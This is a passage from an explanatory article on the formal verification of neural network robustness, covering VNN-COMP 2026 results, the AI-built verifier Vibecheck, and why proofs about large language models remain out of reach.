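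Each problem allows every colour value to change by one brightness level out of 255. The benchmark excludes images for which an attack succeeded or basic linear bounds were enough for a proof, so it contains only the harder cases. It does not show how often a verifier would succeed on an ordinary image.

Language models are much larger. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger vision transformer. The partial certificates for GPT-2 are for real language models, but these are far smaller than Kimi K2.

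Size alone doesn't rule out a proof. The LipNeXt image classifiers, with up to two billion parameters, are probably the largest networks with proved local robustness. The proofs cover only input changes of small Euclidean distance and assume real arithmetic. The method works at this size because its developers fixed the networks' Lipschitz constant at 1 for the proof. For a network trained without this constraint, a verifier must compute useful bounds from the weights.

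Some tools give a weaker guarantee in order to handle larger networks. NNV, which came fifth in 2026, includes a method called conformal prediction. It runs the network on samples and derives bounds that hold with a stated probability. Ladner and colleagues note that this method scales better to large networks and inputs than NNV's exact methods. A rare counterexample may still exist, so the result isn't a proof like those in the Rocq or Lean projects.

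### A verifier written by AI

AI has also begun to contribute to network verification, but mostly by writing tools. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Vibecheck came second of 13 in VNN-COMP 2026. It combines known methods, such as zonotopes, linear bounds with adjustable slopes and mixed-integer programming, with a fast branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. Bak and Wehbe think the solver may be new.

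Bak and Wehbe's team also entered nnenum, an older verifier that came eleventh. Comparing it with Vibecheck exaggerates the advantage of AI-written code, because nnenum ran on only about half the benchmarks and without a graphics processor. The ranking adds up scores from all benchmarks, so skipping one lowers a tool's total. But Vibecheck also finished ahead of established tools that used graphics processors, including PyRAT, NeuralSAT and CORA.

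Vibecheck's second place shows that two people with an AI agent can now quickly build a verifier close to the best. Since it faced the same problems as every other tool and scored lower than α,β-CROWN, its result isn't evidence that verifiers can handle larger networks than before.

Rocq checks Claude's proofs, but when Vibecheck reports that a property holds, the user has to trust Vibecheck's code. The competition penalizes wrong answers, and one benchmark contains hidden counterexamples to catch tools that report false proofs. This testing provides some protection, but a verifier may still have bugs that no benchmark reveals.

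### Has anything comparable happened for networks?

The 2026 competition showed nothing like the jump from a few landmark programs to 123 libraries. This is partly because the contest gave each tool at most 147.5 hours on a single rented machine for all 3,618 problems, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind could run many copies of a powerful model for as long as they liked. Someone who spent weeks of computing time on one network could certainly prove more than a tool can in two minutes.

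Extra computation helps less in verifying networks than extra labour does in verifying software. In the worst case, each level of splits doubles the work, so a thousand times as much computing power allows only about ten more levels (2¹⁰ is 1,024). With software, a thousand times as much labour could cover roughly a thousand times as many functions of similar difficulty.

For the libraries, Claude mainly supplied many invariants and lemmas. Nobody knows whether similarly useful lemmas exist for a typical trained network. A proof about a dense layer cannot treat one neuron as a separate function with a simple contract, because the next layer combines the outputs of all the neurons. A language model could try far more explanations than a team of people, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why a network's many small errors cancel.

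The lack of a specification is an even bigger obstacle for language models. A fuzz test can count any crash as a failure, whatever the program is for, but a language model's code can run without crashing and still produce a harmful or false answer. No existing test defines "harmful" or "false" precisely enough for a proof.

AI-written proofs could help sooner with the software around a network than with the network itself. A verifier such as Vibecheck is an ordinary program with loops, functions and a clear specification: it must never report a false property as proved. Tobler and colleagues proved this for their much simpler robustness certifier without relying on AI to write the proof. Doing the same for a fast verifier that runs on graphics processors would be a large project, but it is closer to what Claude and AlphaProof Code have already done than a proof about a billion trained weights.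 Such a proof would make the verifier's answers more trustworthy but would not let it handle a larger network.
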